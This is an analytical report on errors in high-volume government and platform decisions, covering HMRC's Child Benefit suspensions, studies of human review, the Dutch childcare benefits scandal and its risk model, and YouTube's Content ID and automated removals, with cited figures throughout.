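HMRC also gave up a check when volume grew in its search of flight records for Child Benefit claimants who had left the country. In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff looked for signs of a UK job in payroll records before HMRC suspended any payments. For the 2025 rollout, HMRC moved this check to the end of the process. According to the National Audit Office, it did so because the experienced tax credit staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it thought the check required too much judgement for the temporary workers it used instead. Staff agreed the change at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment.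 In an answer to the UK Parliament (2025), the government said HMRC had left the check out of about 23,500 enquiries "in order to streamline the process".

HMRC suspended payments to about 23,800 families, and by 27 July 2026 it had confirmed about 14,400 as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, with about 100 cases still open, according to its chief executive's letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026).

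The payroll check could have prevented only some of the wrongful suspensions. When HMRC brought back a simplified version in late October, it restored payments to 5,327 families, about 37% of those who proved eligible. Many of the rest were presumably self-employed or not working, whom payroll records can't clear. The late version was also less thorough and gave claimants the benefit of the doubt, so the stricter original might have cleared fewer. People cleared in the pilot never received a letter, but by the time the check cleared people in the rollout, they had already lost payments and had to start collecting documents.

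HMRC also opened enquiries faster than it responded to feedback. It opened 5,240 in the week of 20 October alone, more than in the whole ten-month pilot. Calls from claimants rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 1,131 two weeks later, but HMRC had expected more calls as it expanded and did not see a need to act until mid-October. About 10,200 of the suspensions came in the week of 13 October or later. By mid-September, HMRC had opened only about 2,000 enquiries. If it had paused then and fully investigated a random 100, it would probably have found that most of the families were eligible. A few cases from Northern Ireland would have been enough to reveal the problem with the land border, since 744 of the 826 families investigated there were eligible.

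HMRC told the auditors that no part of this was automated decision-making, because its staff decided on each of the 23,800 suspensions. But those staff relied mainly on the travel data, and the Home Office had warned that the data alone could not establish where someone lived.

### Evidence on whether review works

Many laws treat human involvement as the main safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, 20 of which restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Such a restriction would probably not have stopped the child benefit suspensions. Some rules go further, such as a Washington State law that requires "meaningful human review" before certain agencies act on facial recognition.

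Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies require. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when there is reason to doubt it. Green notes that official guidance usually warns about this bias when it cites evidence. Procedures can make the problem worse. Under CSG's proposal for Michigan, examiners would need a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the software. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too harsh.

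Green also argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse overall, because it reassures the public about a faulty system and lets agencies and vendors blame the front-line worker who approved the system's output. Green would instead require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before using the algorithm.

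This may not be true of everyone who works with algorithms, since a risk score improved social workers' decisions in the Colorado child protection trial. But those workers had information that the score left out, whereas Michigan's examiners followed the software's own rules and HMRC's temporary staff had no payroll check to compare with the flight data. A reviewer with independent information, time to use it and freedom to disagree can have a high q. Without these, q may be close to zero even if somebody signs off every case.

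A study of human decisions allows a cleaner test of q. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over veterans' benefits, and for nearly 15 years it randomly selected 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions for quality review. Full-time staff attorneys read these drafts and wrote to the judge about any legal error they found, so that the judge could correct it before the decision went out. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues) compares reviewed drafts with unreviewed ones, using data on nearly 600,000 cases.

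Ho and colleagues found that review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent decisions back. The small share of cases reviewed can't explain this, because the study compared individual cases that were reviewed with cases that were not. Reviewers didn't have harder cases either, because cases were selected for review at random. The reviews did little to prevent the errors that the court later objected to. But veterans choose whether to go to court, so the study may have missed improvements in cases that never got there.

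The programme also had to produce an accuracy figure, which probably weakened it, because a reviewer who flags more errors makes the organisation look worse. David Ames, a co-author who had run the review office, called the figure "essentially arbitrary" and said it "glossed over quality problems", according to Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws* (2019). The Board raised its output from 52,661 decisions in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018 and still reported 94% accuracy, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later found that the Board had not fully assessed the causes of its most common errors.

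This suggests that a second look may not make up for a larger caseload. The reviewers were specialist lawyers who had whole drafts to review, yet they made no measurable difference to what happened in court.

### Appeals and who pays for them

The person affected has to start an appeal and bears much of the burden. The share of errors that appeals catch is the share of wronged people who appeal multiplied by the share of those who succeed. In Michigan, the success rate was high. The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program* cites the state auditor's conclusion that only 8% of appealed computer-made fraud findings were upheld.

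Few people appealed, though. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved through appeals and 62,784 that nobody appealed. Even if every appeal had corrected a false accusation, appeals would have corrected only about 10% of them. In 2015 the agency also withdrew some 8,500 cases from the queue for hearings and decided them again itself. FOX 17 (2015) reported that by September agency staff had reviewed 7,328 of these and upheld 582. If the final count omits these cases, adding them raises the maximum to about 21%.

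Some people did not know they had anything to appeal. Kohl describes notices sent to old addresses, sometimes six or more years after the person had last dealt with the agency. After 30 days the finding became final, and the agency could refuse to consider whether it was true. Those who did appeal joined a backlog of unemployment appeals that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Judges, like examiners, have limited time, so a surge in wrong decisions also delays the appeals that could correct them.

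Grant Bauserman, whose name is on the Michigan Supreme Court case, appealed on time. The agency had told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. It seized his tax refund the following June, while the dispute was unresolved, and did not accept until September that he had been entitled to his benefits all along. He got his money back, but an appeal that takes nine months comes too late for someone who needs the money for rent. *Workers Denied* (2025), a report by the US workers' rights group NELP, similarly points out that when a state wrongly refuses people unemployment benefits, they still have to find money for housing and food while they wait for the reversal.

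When an agency checks less, its budget shows the savings but not the hours other people spend proving it wrong. HMRC expected its enquiries to place only a small administrative burden on eligible families. It then sent many of them, probably the majority, a 14-page form with more than 70 questions, and asked for bank statements, travel tickets, a school letter and a medical summary. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about 22 pence for each of the 14,400 eligible families. HMRC cited the low compensation as a sign that claimants had few complaints, but a parent who has spent weeks getting a payment restored may not want to open another case with the same office.

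HMRC has since taken back some of this work. When it restarted the enquiries in March 2026, it restored the payroll check, dropped the school and medical letters, and gave people a month to reply before it stopped any payment. It began with 50 new enquiries a week and had opened almost 4,100 by late July. Almost half of the about 650 cases it had closed by then involved ineligible claimants, compared with 39% in the first rollout. That share may still change, because eligible people's cases closed sooner in the first rollout, when only 8% of the cases closed by the end of December involved ineligible claimants. HMRC now expects the measure to save less than the £350 million it forecast in 2024, but has not published a new estimate.

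## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: the harm of each error

Between 2009 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority made parents repay whole years of childcare allowance over small gaps in their paperwork, and treated many of them as fraudsters. Software helped choose whose applications officials checked, but officials made the decisions, and the software sent them only a few hundred childcare cases a month. The damage was large mostly because each finding against a family did it so much harm.

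The allowance dates from 2005 and covers part of the cost of registered childcare, with a larger share for poorer families. The parent pays the rest, known as the personal contribution. The tax authority's benefits department pays the allowance in advance and settles the final amount after the year ends. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, the department's computer system was so poor until 2011 that staff could verify claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. In 2013 the press exposed a Bulgarian gang that had claimed other benefits using fake addresses. The department then received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by cutting wrongly awarded benefits.

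### What the software did

From April 2013 to November 2019 the department used a *risk classification model* for childcare allowance and housing benefit. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, describes the monthly routine:

1. Before each payment run, the software gave every new or changed application a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.
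2. The department passed the highest-scoring applications to officials. The number depended on how many staff were free.
3. An official compared the application with the legal requirements and, if something looked wrong, asked the parent for documents.
4. In the meantime the department held back a new allowance, sometimes for months. If the parent already received one, it kept paying the old amount and held back only the increase.
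5. The official raised, lowered or stopped the allowance, or left it unchanged.

The officials saw neither the score nor the reason a file was selected, so they could not defer to the software's advice in the usual way. They may still have guessed that a selected file was suspect.

Staff had trained the model on thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. It used several dozen features, including income, existing benefit debts, whether the parent was single, the number of children, and the distance between home and childcare. A small personal contribution often raised the score, as did lacking Dutch nationality. Staff included the nationality feature partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because they had found more mistakes in applications from foreigners. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch.

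In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) judged this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory because the department could have managed with less intrusive data. The department removed the feature from the childcare model in October 2018, after it had stopped helping to predict errors. Removing it earlier would not have made the selection neutral. Among the 1,000 highest childcare scores, the ministry found a disproportionate number of single parents, city dwellers, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes under €20,000.

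The department also trained later versions of the model on checks that earlier versions had triggered. If an official stopped an allowance because a parent had not answered a letter, that file presumably became an example of an incorrect application, and similar families would then score higher. Some of the training data came from randomly chosen applications, which would have limited this effect.

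### What the checks found

From 2014 to 2019, the model triggered 26,054 childcare checks on 20,022 people, according to the benefits department's later count in *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. Robodebt sent as many letters as there were checks in about nine days.

| Result of the check | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance stopped | 10,181 | 39% |
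| Allowance lowered | 6,155 | 24% |
| Allowance unchanged | 7,866 | 30% |
| Allowance raised | 1,813 | 7% |

Officials cut or stopped the allowance in 63% of checks, but that figure is not the model's precision, because it counts allowances stopped for lack of a reply together with those stopped because the childcare never existed. In 7,946 checks the department asked for documents and received none. It stopped 6,699 allowances after sending a request but no reminder. The final award was also €1,021 higher on average than the amount set after the check, perhaps because some parents produced their documents later.

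These figures include no error rate for applications that officials picked themselves, so they also don't show that the model chose better than people would have.

### Investigations of whole childcare agencies

A separate team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, investigated people it suspected of organising fraud, including owners of childcare agencies. The department would then stop the allowance of every parent who used a suspect agency, sometimes without warning and before checking any of them individually. Managers called the method "80/20" because they assumed that 80% of the parents were in the wrong and 20% were not. The Dutch House of Representatives found no figures to support that ratio.

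Even if the ratio had been right, an agency with 300 clients would have had 60 innocent ones, and all 60 would have lost their allowance at once. These errors were correlated even without software, because officials applied the same suspicion to everyone on a list. In the best-known case, CAF 11, investigators found no evidence of fraud at the agency, but the department pursued the parents anyway. By December 2019 it had compensated 280 of the 287 parents.

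The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that staff had searched for applicants by nationality when they followed up tips about organised fraud, and judged that this was also discriminatory.

### How many victims the model had selected

The model selected 20,022 people for a childcare check, and the agency that runs the compensation scheme later recognised 4,451 of them as victims. Adding those selected for housing benefit brings the number to 5,439. By June 2026 about 44,000 people had received compensation, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The model had therefore selected roughly one in eight of them. The newspaper NRC has reported that 20,000 of the 44,000 were not real victims. If that is correct, and all 5,439 were real victims, the share rises to about 23%.

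Both shares are approximate. The count of selected victims dates from around January 2024, so it excludes anyone recognised later, and it leaves out 2013, for which the data are incomplete. A family's inclusion in the count also does not mean that the model's check harmed them, since a parent might have passed that check and lost the allowance two years later in a CAF investigation.

On the other hand, 22% of the people selected for childcare checks became recognised victims. About 583,000 households receive the allowance, so at most about 8% of all recipients became recognised victims. Either the checks themselves did a good deal of harm, or the model and the fraud investigators tended to pick similar families, and probably both are true.

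### Losing a year's allowance over a small gap

Under the *all-or-nothing* rule, parents had to prove they had paid the full childcare bill for the year and show a complete, signed contract. If part of a payment was missing, or the contract omitted the hourly rate, the department set the whole year's allowance at zero and demanded back everything it had paid out. In one case that reached the Council of State, the country's highest court for benefit disputes, a parent had paid €11,775.56 of a €11,891 bill. The department set the year's allowance at zero because €115.44 was missing.

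The law did not clearly require this. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised the department that it could lower the allowance instead, judging each case on its merits, and called the strict reading only "arguable". The department chose the strict reading because it thought it was dealing with fraud. Five years earlier, the cabinet had rejected a clause allowing exceptions for hardship. According to the Dutch House of Representatives, the cabinet reasoned, in effect, that the department should work like a machine because it had so many benefits to pay.

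In an invented example, a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, and the allowance covers 90% of it, or €10,800. An official wrongly concludes that €600 of the bill is unpaid, perhaps because the office has lost a receipt. The family must repay 90% of €600, or €540, under proportionate recovery, but the full €10,800 under the all-or-nothing rule. Suppose officials check 1,000 such families, make this mistake with 100 and correct 20 of the mistakes in time.

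| | Proportionate recovery | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Families checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate (of families checked) | 10% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 20% | 20% |
| Uncaught errors | 80 | 80 |
| Harm per error | €540 | €10,800 |
| Total harm | €43,200 | €864,000 |

Total harm is 20 times as large, although the officials are no less accurate. They would have to cut their error rate from 10% to 0.5% to offset the stricter rule through accuracy alone. Better inspection could also offset it, but only by catching 96% of the errors.

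The table leaves out families who really had paid €600 too little. If there were 100 such families, proportionate recovery would rightly take €540 from each. The all-or-nothing rule would take a further €10,260 from each, or just over €1 million in total. By its own standard, the department would have made no errors in these cases, so it could have had a perfect accuracy record and still done more harm than the 80 mistakes did.

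Poorer families also lost the most under the rule. A better-off family with the same €12,000 bill and an allowance of 40% would lose €4,800 through the same mistake. The model directed officials towards applications from families with low incomes and small personal contributions, where the most money was at stake. The average allowance in the childcare checks was €9,971 before review, and the average cut was €4,488. About 18% of the checks led to a cut of more than €10,000.

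The department defended the rule as a deterrent. It argued that parents who overstated their costs would lose nothing by trying if they only had to pay back the excess, since most would never be checked. This is a weakness of proportionate recovery. But under the rule, a parent who mislaid a receipt lost as much as one who invented the childcare, and the department could already fine people who cheated. The Council of State eventually accepted that the rule might deter abuse, but not that this justified taking the whole allowance from someone who had paid part of the bill.

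### Why appeals did not help

For most of the decade the courts upheld the rule. In a 2011 housing benefit case, the Council of State held that the department had no power to reduce a repayment demand, and it later applied the same reasoning to childcare. In June 2016 it ruled that the department could not take into account costs that a parent could show they had paid. It made exceptions for rounding differences and, in April 2019, for the parent who was €115.44 short. It did not abandon the rule until 23 October 2019, when it required the department to weigh the consequences for the parent.

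When judges accept a harmful rule, an appeal can correct only departures from it. The department asked the courts to confirm its strict reading of the law, then treated their rulings as proof that it had no choice. Officials told ministers that only a change in the law would help, but never proposed one.

Of the 20,022 people whose childcare checks the model triggered, 1,559 lodged an objection with the department and 200 went on to appeal to a court. Objections took 118 days on average and appeals 292, and families still had to pay for childcare while they waited.

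### Refusing payment plans

A parent who could not repay at once could normally ask for a personal payment plan. The department set monthly instalments that the parent could afford, and after two years it asked for nothing more, although it could deduct what was left from benefits and tax refunds for another three years. It refused the plan if it thought the debt was due to the parent's intent or gross negligence. The parent then had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, and if they fell behind, the department could seize their car or force the sale of their home. Parents labelled this way could also be shut out of debt counselling.

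Suppose the family in the example owes €10,800 and can spare €50 a month. Under a personal plan, it would pay €1,200 over two years. With the label, it would have to pay €450 a month, nine times as much, on a debt that the all-or-nothing rule had already made 20 times as large.

The department applied the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019, often because a parent had been late in reporting that childcare had stopped. About two-thirds of requests for a personal plan failed because of the label. A random check later found that 94% of the labels were unjustified by current criteria. This figure includes cases where the department had not properly recorded its reasons or had not told the parent what they were, so it does not show that 94% of these people were innocent. But the department had no adequate basis for treating them as cheats. A 2016 memo proposed labelling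 everyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare allowance, without any check, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests. It is not known whether the department did so.

The model played a small part in this too. The label went to 2,546 people after the model's checks, or about 7% to 10% of everyone who received it.

### The scale of the harm

Early estimates usually held that the department had wrongly treated about 26,000 parents as fraudsters. More than 68,000 people have since come forward as victims, and 44,000 have received compensation. The later figures are larger partly because the compensation scheme covers more than false accusations of fraud.

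Nobody has a complete total for the debts. According to one official memo, the unpaid claims against people with the label came to €192 million for 2005 to 2012 alone. Many families also lost jobs and homes, or broke up.

The most disputed figure is the number of children taken into care. Between 2015 and 2020 the authorities removed more than 1,100 children of affected parents, according to DutchNews.nl's *Over 1,100 children of childcare benefit victims taken into care* (2021), which cites the national statistics office. NL Times lists the loss of custody among the consequences of the repayment demands, but the statistics office said more research was needed to show whether the accusations had led to the removals. Some of these families would have had contact with child protection anyway, since the department pursued many poor single parents. But it is also hard to believe that years of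 forced repayments never led to a child's removal. Estimating how often they did would require comparing these families with similar ones that had no such debts.

The 2020 inquiry concluded that the administration, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021. A second inquiry, also by the Dutch House of Representatives, looked at fraud policy more widely. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), its 2024 report, found that badly made laws had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes. It also blamed members of parliament for demanding tough measures and warned that the same thing could happen again.

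### An algorithmic failure, or a failure of law and officials

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model an "algorithmic decision-making system". The report's press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), says that the model's designers built racial profiling into it and that tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud as a result.

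The data protection authority's findings support the charge of discrimination, but the claim about tens of thousands of victims is much harder to defend. The model selected about 20,000 people for childcare checks in six years, and fewer than a quarter of them were later recognised as victims. It came into use in 2013, four years after the department adopted the all-or-nothing rule. It also covered only advance payments, whereas the department made many of its repayment demands after the year had ended.

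*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a government study, compared how officials handled 1,200 files that the model had selected and 1,200 that officials had selected in other ways. It found no sign that officials treated the model's cases more harshly. They telephoned the parent, the childcare provider or the landlord in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. In the childcare files where a parent had not fully answered a request for documents, they sent a reminder in 71 of the model's 221 cases and 14 of the 197 others.

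This evidence is useful but limited. The department's own staff read the files, though two outside professors reviewed the method. The comparison group for housing benefit proved unsuitable. The researchers recorded which steps officials had taken, but not whether their decisions were right. Equal treatment after selection also doesn't excuse the selection. Even if officials are equally harsh to everyone they check, a model that sends them more foreign parents exposes more foreign parents to that harshness.

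Without the model, officials would have spent the same fixed amount of time on other files, probably those with the largest allowances, which the department already considered risky. Total harm might have been much the same, although it would have fallen on partly different families. If the department had kept the model but dropped the all-or-nothing rule, most of the people the model selected would have faced a delay and a repayment in proportion to the gap. The rule and the refusal of payment plans therefore explain far more of the total harm than the model does, though the model helps to explain which families suffered it.

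The department also used the scores outside the monthly checks, so they may have had some influence there. The consultancy PwC concluded in 2023 that using the scores in joint work with other bodies had not directly led the department to cut or stop allowances.

### Errors in mass compensation

The government decided in 2020 to compensate the victims and expected there to be several thousand. If each of the 44,000 recipients got at least €30,000, the payments have cost more than €1.3 billion, excluding the cost of running the scheme.

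In June 2026 NRC reported that at least 20,000 of these parents had not been victims. According to NL Times, the report drew on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos. The parents had qualified because the department had supposedly stopped their allowance without first sending a "stop letter", which would have given them a chance to respond. The government treated a missing letter as evidence of bias. But the department had a record of the letters it had sent, and officials had warned from the start that many of these parents had received one. The sources said that successive ministers responsible for the scheme knew about the record and blocked its use because they feared seeming to treat parents unfairly again.

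If this is right, about 45% of the decisions to pay were wrong, and they cost at least €600 million. Like the investigations of whole agencies, these decisions applied one untested assumption to thousands of people, this time in their favour. Some of the 20,000 may still have suffered under the all-or-nothing rule, since a parent could receive a stop letter and then lose a year's allowance over a small gap. But that would be a different ground for compensation, and establishing it would have required someone to look at the file.

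The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report. It said there had been a "widely shared assumption" at the start that the letter records were incomplete, so the government chose to believe parents who said they had received nothing. It added that it could not reliably determine how many payments were wrong "without reassessing all individual files".

Believing the parents was reasonable at first, because wrongly refusing a real victim does more damage than wrongly paying someone €30,000, and the department had lost documents before. But whether the lenient rule was worth €600 million depends on how many real victims the records would have excluded. If each wrongful refusal did €100,000 of harm, an invented figure, the rule would have had to protect at least 6,000 real victims. That is a quarter of the roughly 24,000 who remain if NRC's figure is right. Earlier in 2026 the government's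 audit service concluded that the accuracy of the records was not in doubt, so they are unlikely to have excluded that many.

The ministry is right that it would have to reopen every file to identify each wrong payment. But it could estimate the share of wrong payments to within about five percentage points by comparing a random sample of 400 files with the letter records.

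## Automated content takedowns: low error rates at very large volume

Each wrong decision in the Dutch scandal did great damage, but a typical mistake by the software that online platforms use loses someone a little advertising money or annoys them for an hour. Such software makes billions of decisions a year about videos, posts and links. Some of it also has a low measured error rate, so it is a fairer test than Robodebt of the claim that accuracy offsets volume.

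Many automated takedowns enforce copyright. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform is generally not liable for what its users upload as long as it takes material down when the copyright owner sends a valid notice. Sending notices one at a time is slow, and by 2022 users were uploading 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, according to *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026). YouTube's Content ID system finds copied material without waiting for a notice.

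### How Content ID makes a claim

YouTube's *How Content ID works* and the company's transparency reports describe the process:

1. A rights holder, such as a record label or film studio, gives YouTube *reference files*, which are copies of the recordings it owns. It also chooses in advance what should happen to any video that contains them. It can block the video, take the advertising revenue (sometimes sharing it with the uploader), or just track the viewing figures. The choice can differ by country.
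2. YouTube turns each file into a digital *fingerprint* and scans uploaded videos for matches.
3. When the software finds a match, it makes a claim on the video and applies the rights holder's choice.
4. The uploader can accept the claim, cut out the material or dispute the claim. The rights holder then has 30 days to release the claim or reinstate it. If it doesn't reply, the claim lapses.
5. An uploader whose dispute fails can appeal. The rights holder then has seven days to give up the claim or file a legal removal request, which can put a *copyright strike* on the uploader's account. An uploader who collects enough strikes loses the channel.

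Few companies have access. In 2025 only 4,454 rights holders used Content ID, and they made an average of about 560,000 claims each.

A fingerprint can show that a video contains a certain recording, but not whether the uploader has a licence, whether the company that supplied the reference file owns the recording, or whether the law allows the use, as it often does for a short extract in a review. Software can therefore be very good at matching and still make many claims that are legally wrong.

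### Automated and manual claims in 2024

Some rights holders can also search for copies themselves and claim them manually. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* gives figures for both automated and manual claims, from which we can calculate the number of disputes.

| | Automated | Manual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2.2 billion | 6.9 million | about 320 |
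| Share that uploaders disputed | 0.54% | 1.13% | 0.48 |
| Disputes | about 11.9 million | about 78,000 | about 150 |

Uploaders disputed automated claims about half as often as manual ones, but automated claims still led to roughly 150 times as many disputes. Automated claims would have led to only 78,000 disputes if uploaders had disputed about one in 28,000 of them.

YouTube attributes the lower rate to years of tuning its software. That may be part of the reason, but manual claims also involve harder cases. Rights holders use them for videos that the software missed, often because the uploader had disguised the copy or used only a moment of it, and a brief extract is more likely to be lawful. The gap in dispute rates is therefore weak evidence that software is more accurate than a person looking at the same video.

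Most of Content ID's 2.2 billion claims are decisions that people did not make before the software existed. At one minute per claim, the work would occupy about 20,000 full-time staff, and rights holders would probably have let most of the copies go. The disputes over Content ID's claims therefore have to be weighed against the copying that nobody would otherwise have dealt with.

The number of claims rose by 14% to 2,502,941,368 in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes, down from 70% the year before. Both rates fell slightly, but the number of successful disputes rose from roughly 8.3 million to 8.7 million because the growth in claims more than offset the lower rates.

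### What disputes can and can't measure

YouTube has published the most detailed breakdown for claims made in the second half of 2023.

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 | |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 4,180,335 | 0.41% of claims |
| Successful disputes | 2,775,188 | 66% of disputes |
| Failed disputes that uploaders appealed | 84,665 | 6% of failed disputes |
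| All appeals, including those that skipped the dispute stage | 179,008 | |
| Successful appeals | 97,175 | 54% of appeals |

Successful disputes and appeals add up to about 2.9 million withdrawn claims, or 0.28% of the total. This is not a reliable minimum for the error rate, because no neutral reviewer decides whether the withdrawn claims were mistakes. An uploader wins if the rights holder gives up the claim or doesn't respond within the 30 days. A studio may well ignore a dispute over a video that earns nothing, even if the claim was valid.

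Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* (2021) calculates that Content ID made "at least" 2.2 million unjustified claims in the first half of 2021. That figure is the 60% of 3.7 million disputes that uploaders won. "At least" is a little too strong, because winning a dispute does not prove that the claim was wrong.

The opposite distortion is probably much larger. Rights holders judge disputes about their own claims, and about 1.3 million uploaders gave up after the rights holder rejected their dispute, even though more than half of the appeals that were filed succeeded. Uploaders with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so those who gave up might not have had the same success rate, but it would be surprising if nearly all of them were in the wrong.

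Many people also never dispute a claim. Creators told EFF, a US digital rights group, that they feared a dispute would end in a strike and the loss of their channel. One music reviewer accepts every claim because fighting one can take months, and so loses most or all of the direct income from the videos. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We learn through mistakes*, found that most of the creators they interviewed changed or avoided material before posting because they expected copyright trouble. When a creator cuts a lawful extract before uploading, the cut isn't counted as an error because no claim was ever made.

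The dispute rate also depends on how much the uploader stands to lose. In 2025 uploaders contested 9.9% of copyright removals requested through YouTube's public web form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. The form attracts far more abuse than Content ID, and YouTube rejected over 6% of the requests as likely false claims of ownership. But a removal request also takes down the whole video and puts the account at risk, whereas a Content ID claim usually only redirects advertising money. Uploaders would therefore contest removals more often even if both systems were equally accurate.

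### An audit with test videos

Researchers can avoid these problems by uploading videos that they already know should or should not be flagged. In *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos in private mode and recorded which ones Content ID flagged. They found that the rates of over-enforcement (flagging videos that should have been left alone) and under-enforcement (leaving alone videos that should have been flagged) were both 45%.

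These rates are compatible with a dispute rate of half a percent because they have different denominators. Suppose that 99% of the uploads containing someone else's recording infringe copyright. If Content ID flags 55% of those and 45% of the lawful ones, only about 0.8% of its claims are wrong. If 90% infringe, about 8% are wrong. The actual mix on YouTube can't be inferred from the audit, because the researchers chose their videos to test different kinds of work. But the audit does show that someone who uploads lawful material of the kind they tested has a high chance of a false claim, even if few claims are wrong overall.

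More accurate matching would not fix two problems with Content ID that Bechtold and colleagues describe. They consider the matching technology advanced and blame most of the over-enforcement on copyright trolls, who claim works they don't own. They also found that Content ID protected major labels' music better than independent labels' music, and traced the imbalances mainly to YouTube's rules on who may use the system.

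A false or careless reference file causes correlated errors, because the software applies it to every video that matches. In one case YouTube describes, a news channel supplied a programme containing freely usable NASA footage of a Mars rover. Content ID then made claims against other channels that had shown the same footage, including NASA's own. YouTube estimates that one bad file can affect thousands of videos.

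Old music causes similar problems because many companies sell recordings of the same works. A German music professor named Kaiser received a claim less than three minutes after uploading a talk with copyright-free music in the background, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads*. YouTube quickly restored the video after Kaiser objected. Kaiser then opened a test account, uploaded copyright-free recordings of Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner, and received claims for those too.

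Errors with a shared cause are also easier to undo. YouTube has a team that uses software to look for suspicious reference files and asks the owners to review them. If an owner doesn't respond, YouTube deletes the file, which releases every claim based on it. One person can correct thousands of errors this way, including those nobody disputed. A dispute frees only one video and leaves the faulty file in place unless someone notices the pattern.

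### Copyright notices to Google Search

Automated senders had overwhelmed the older system of copyright notices before Content ID reached its present size. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests sent over six months, most of them to Google Search. About 4.2% of the sampled requests targeted material that didn't match the work the sender was trying to protect. At that rate, about 4.5 million of all the requests would have been misdirected. Almost 30% of the sampled requests raised some question about their validity.

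Google Search received more than five billion takedown requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. That is about 23 times the yearly rate in the 2016 study. For the number of misdirected requests to stay the same, their share would have had to fall from 4.2% to about 0.2%.

The error rate may have fallen substantially. One company, Link-Busters, sent 3.2 billion of the takedown requests on behalf of book publishers. It concentrates on a small group of pirate libraries and has a good record for accuracy. Most of the growth may therefore have come from easy cases, whereas Robodebt's expansion brought in weaker ones.

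Google removed 54% of the reported links. Another 35% were not in its index, and it blacklisted them to keep them from appearing later. About 8% were duplicates. Google took no action on the remaining 3% or so, which would be about 150 million requests. These included links to Wikipedia, newspapers and government websites.

The 3% covers only the problems that Google noticed, so it is not the error rate of either the senders or Google. TorrentFreak observes that Google usually spots a mistake when the site is well known. Small sites have less protection. Blacklisting makes errors even harder to find, because the owner of a page that has never appeared in search results won't see a sudden drop in visitors.

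### YouTube's automated removals in spring 2020

The clearest evidence on what happens when people stop checking automated decisions comes from YouTube's enforcement of its rules on violence, nudity and child safety, which is separate from its copyright enforcement. When the Covid-19 pandemic sent its reviewers home in March 2020, YouTube had to remove more videos without human review or leave more harmful ones online. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose to rely more on its software. YouTube removed more videos in the following three months than in any earlier quarter.

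The table combines figures from Tubefilter (2020) and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* with figures for a later quarter from Google (2022).

| | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 5.6 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 271,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 40,000 | 161,000 | 29,000 |
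| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | about 24% | 50% | 11% |
| Reinstated share of removals | about 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

Reinstatements rose fourfold from the first quarter to the second, because removals rose by a factor of 1.9 and the share of removals that YouTube reversed rose by a factor of 2.1. People appealed at almost the same rate as before, so a greater willingness to complain can't explain the rise in that share. YouTube may have judged appeals more generously that spring, but the software was probably wrong more often than the earlier combination of software and reviewers.

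YouTube expected this. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, acknowledged that the machines could not be as precise as people, and the company later brought more reviewers back. Both the error rate and the volume rose in the spring of 2020, so that period doesn't show that an accurate machine can cause harm through volume alone.

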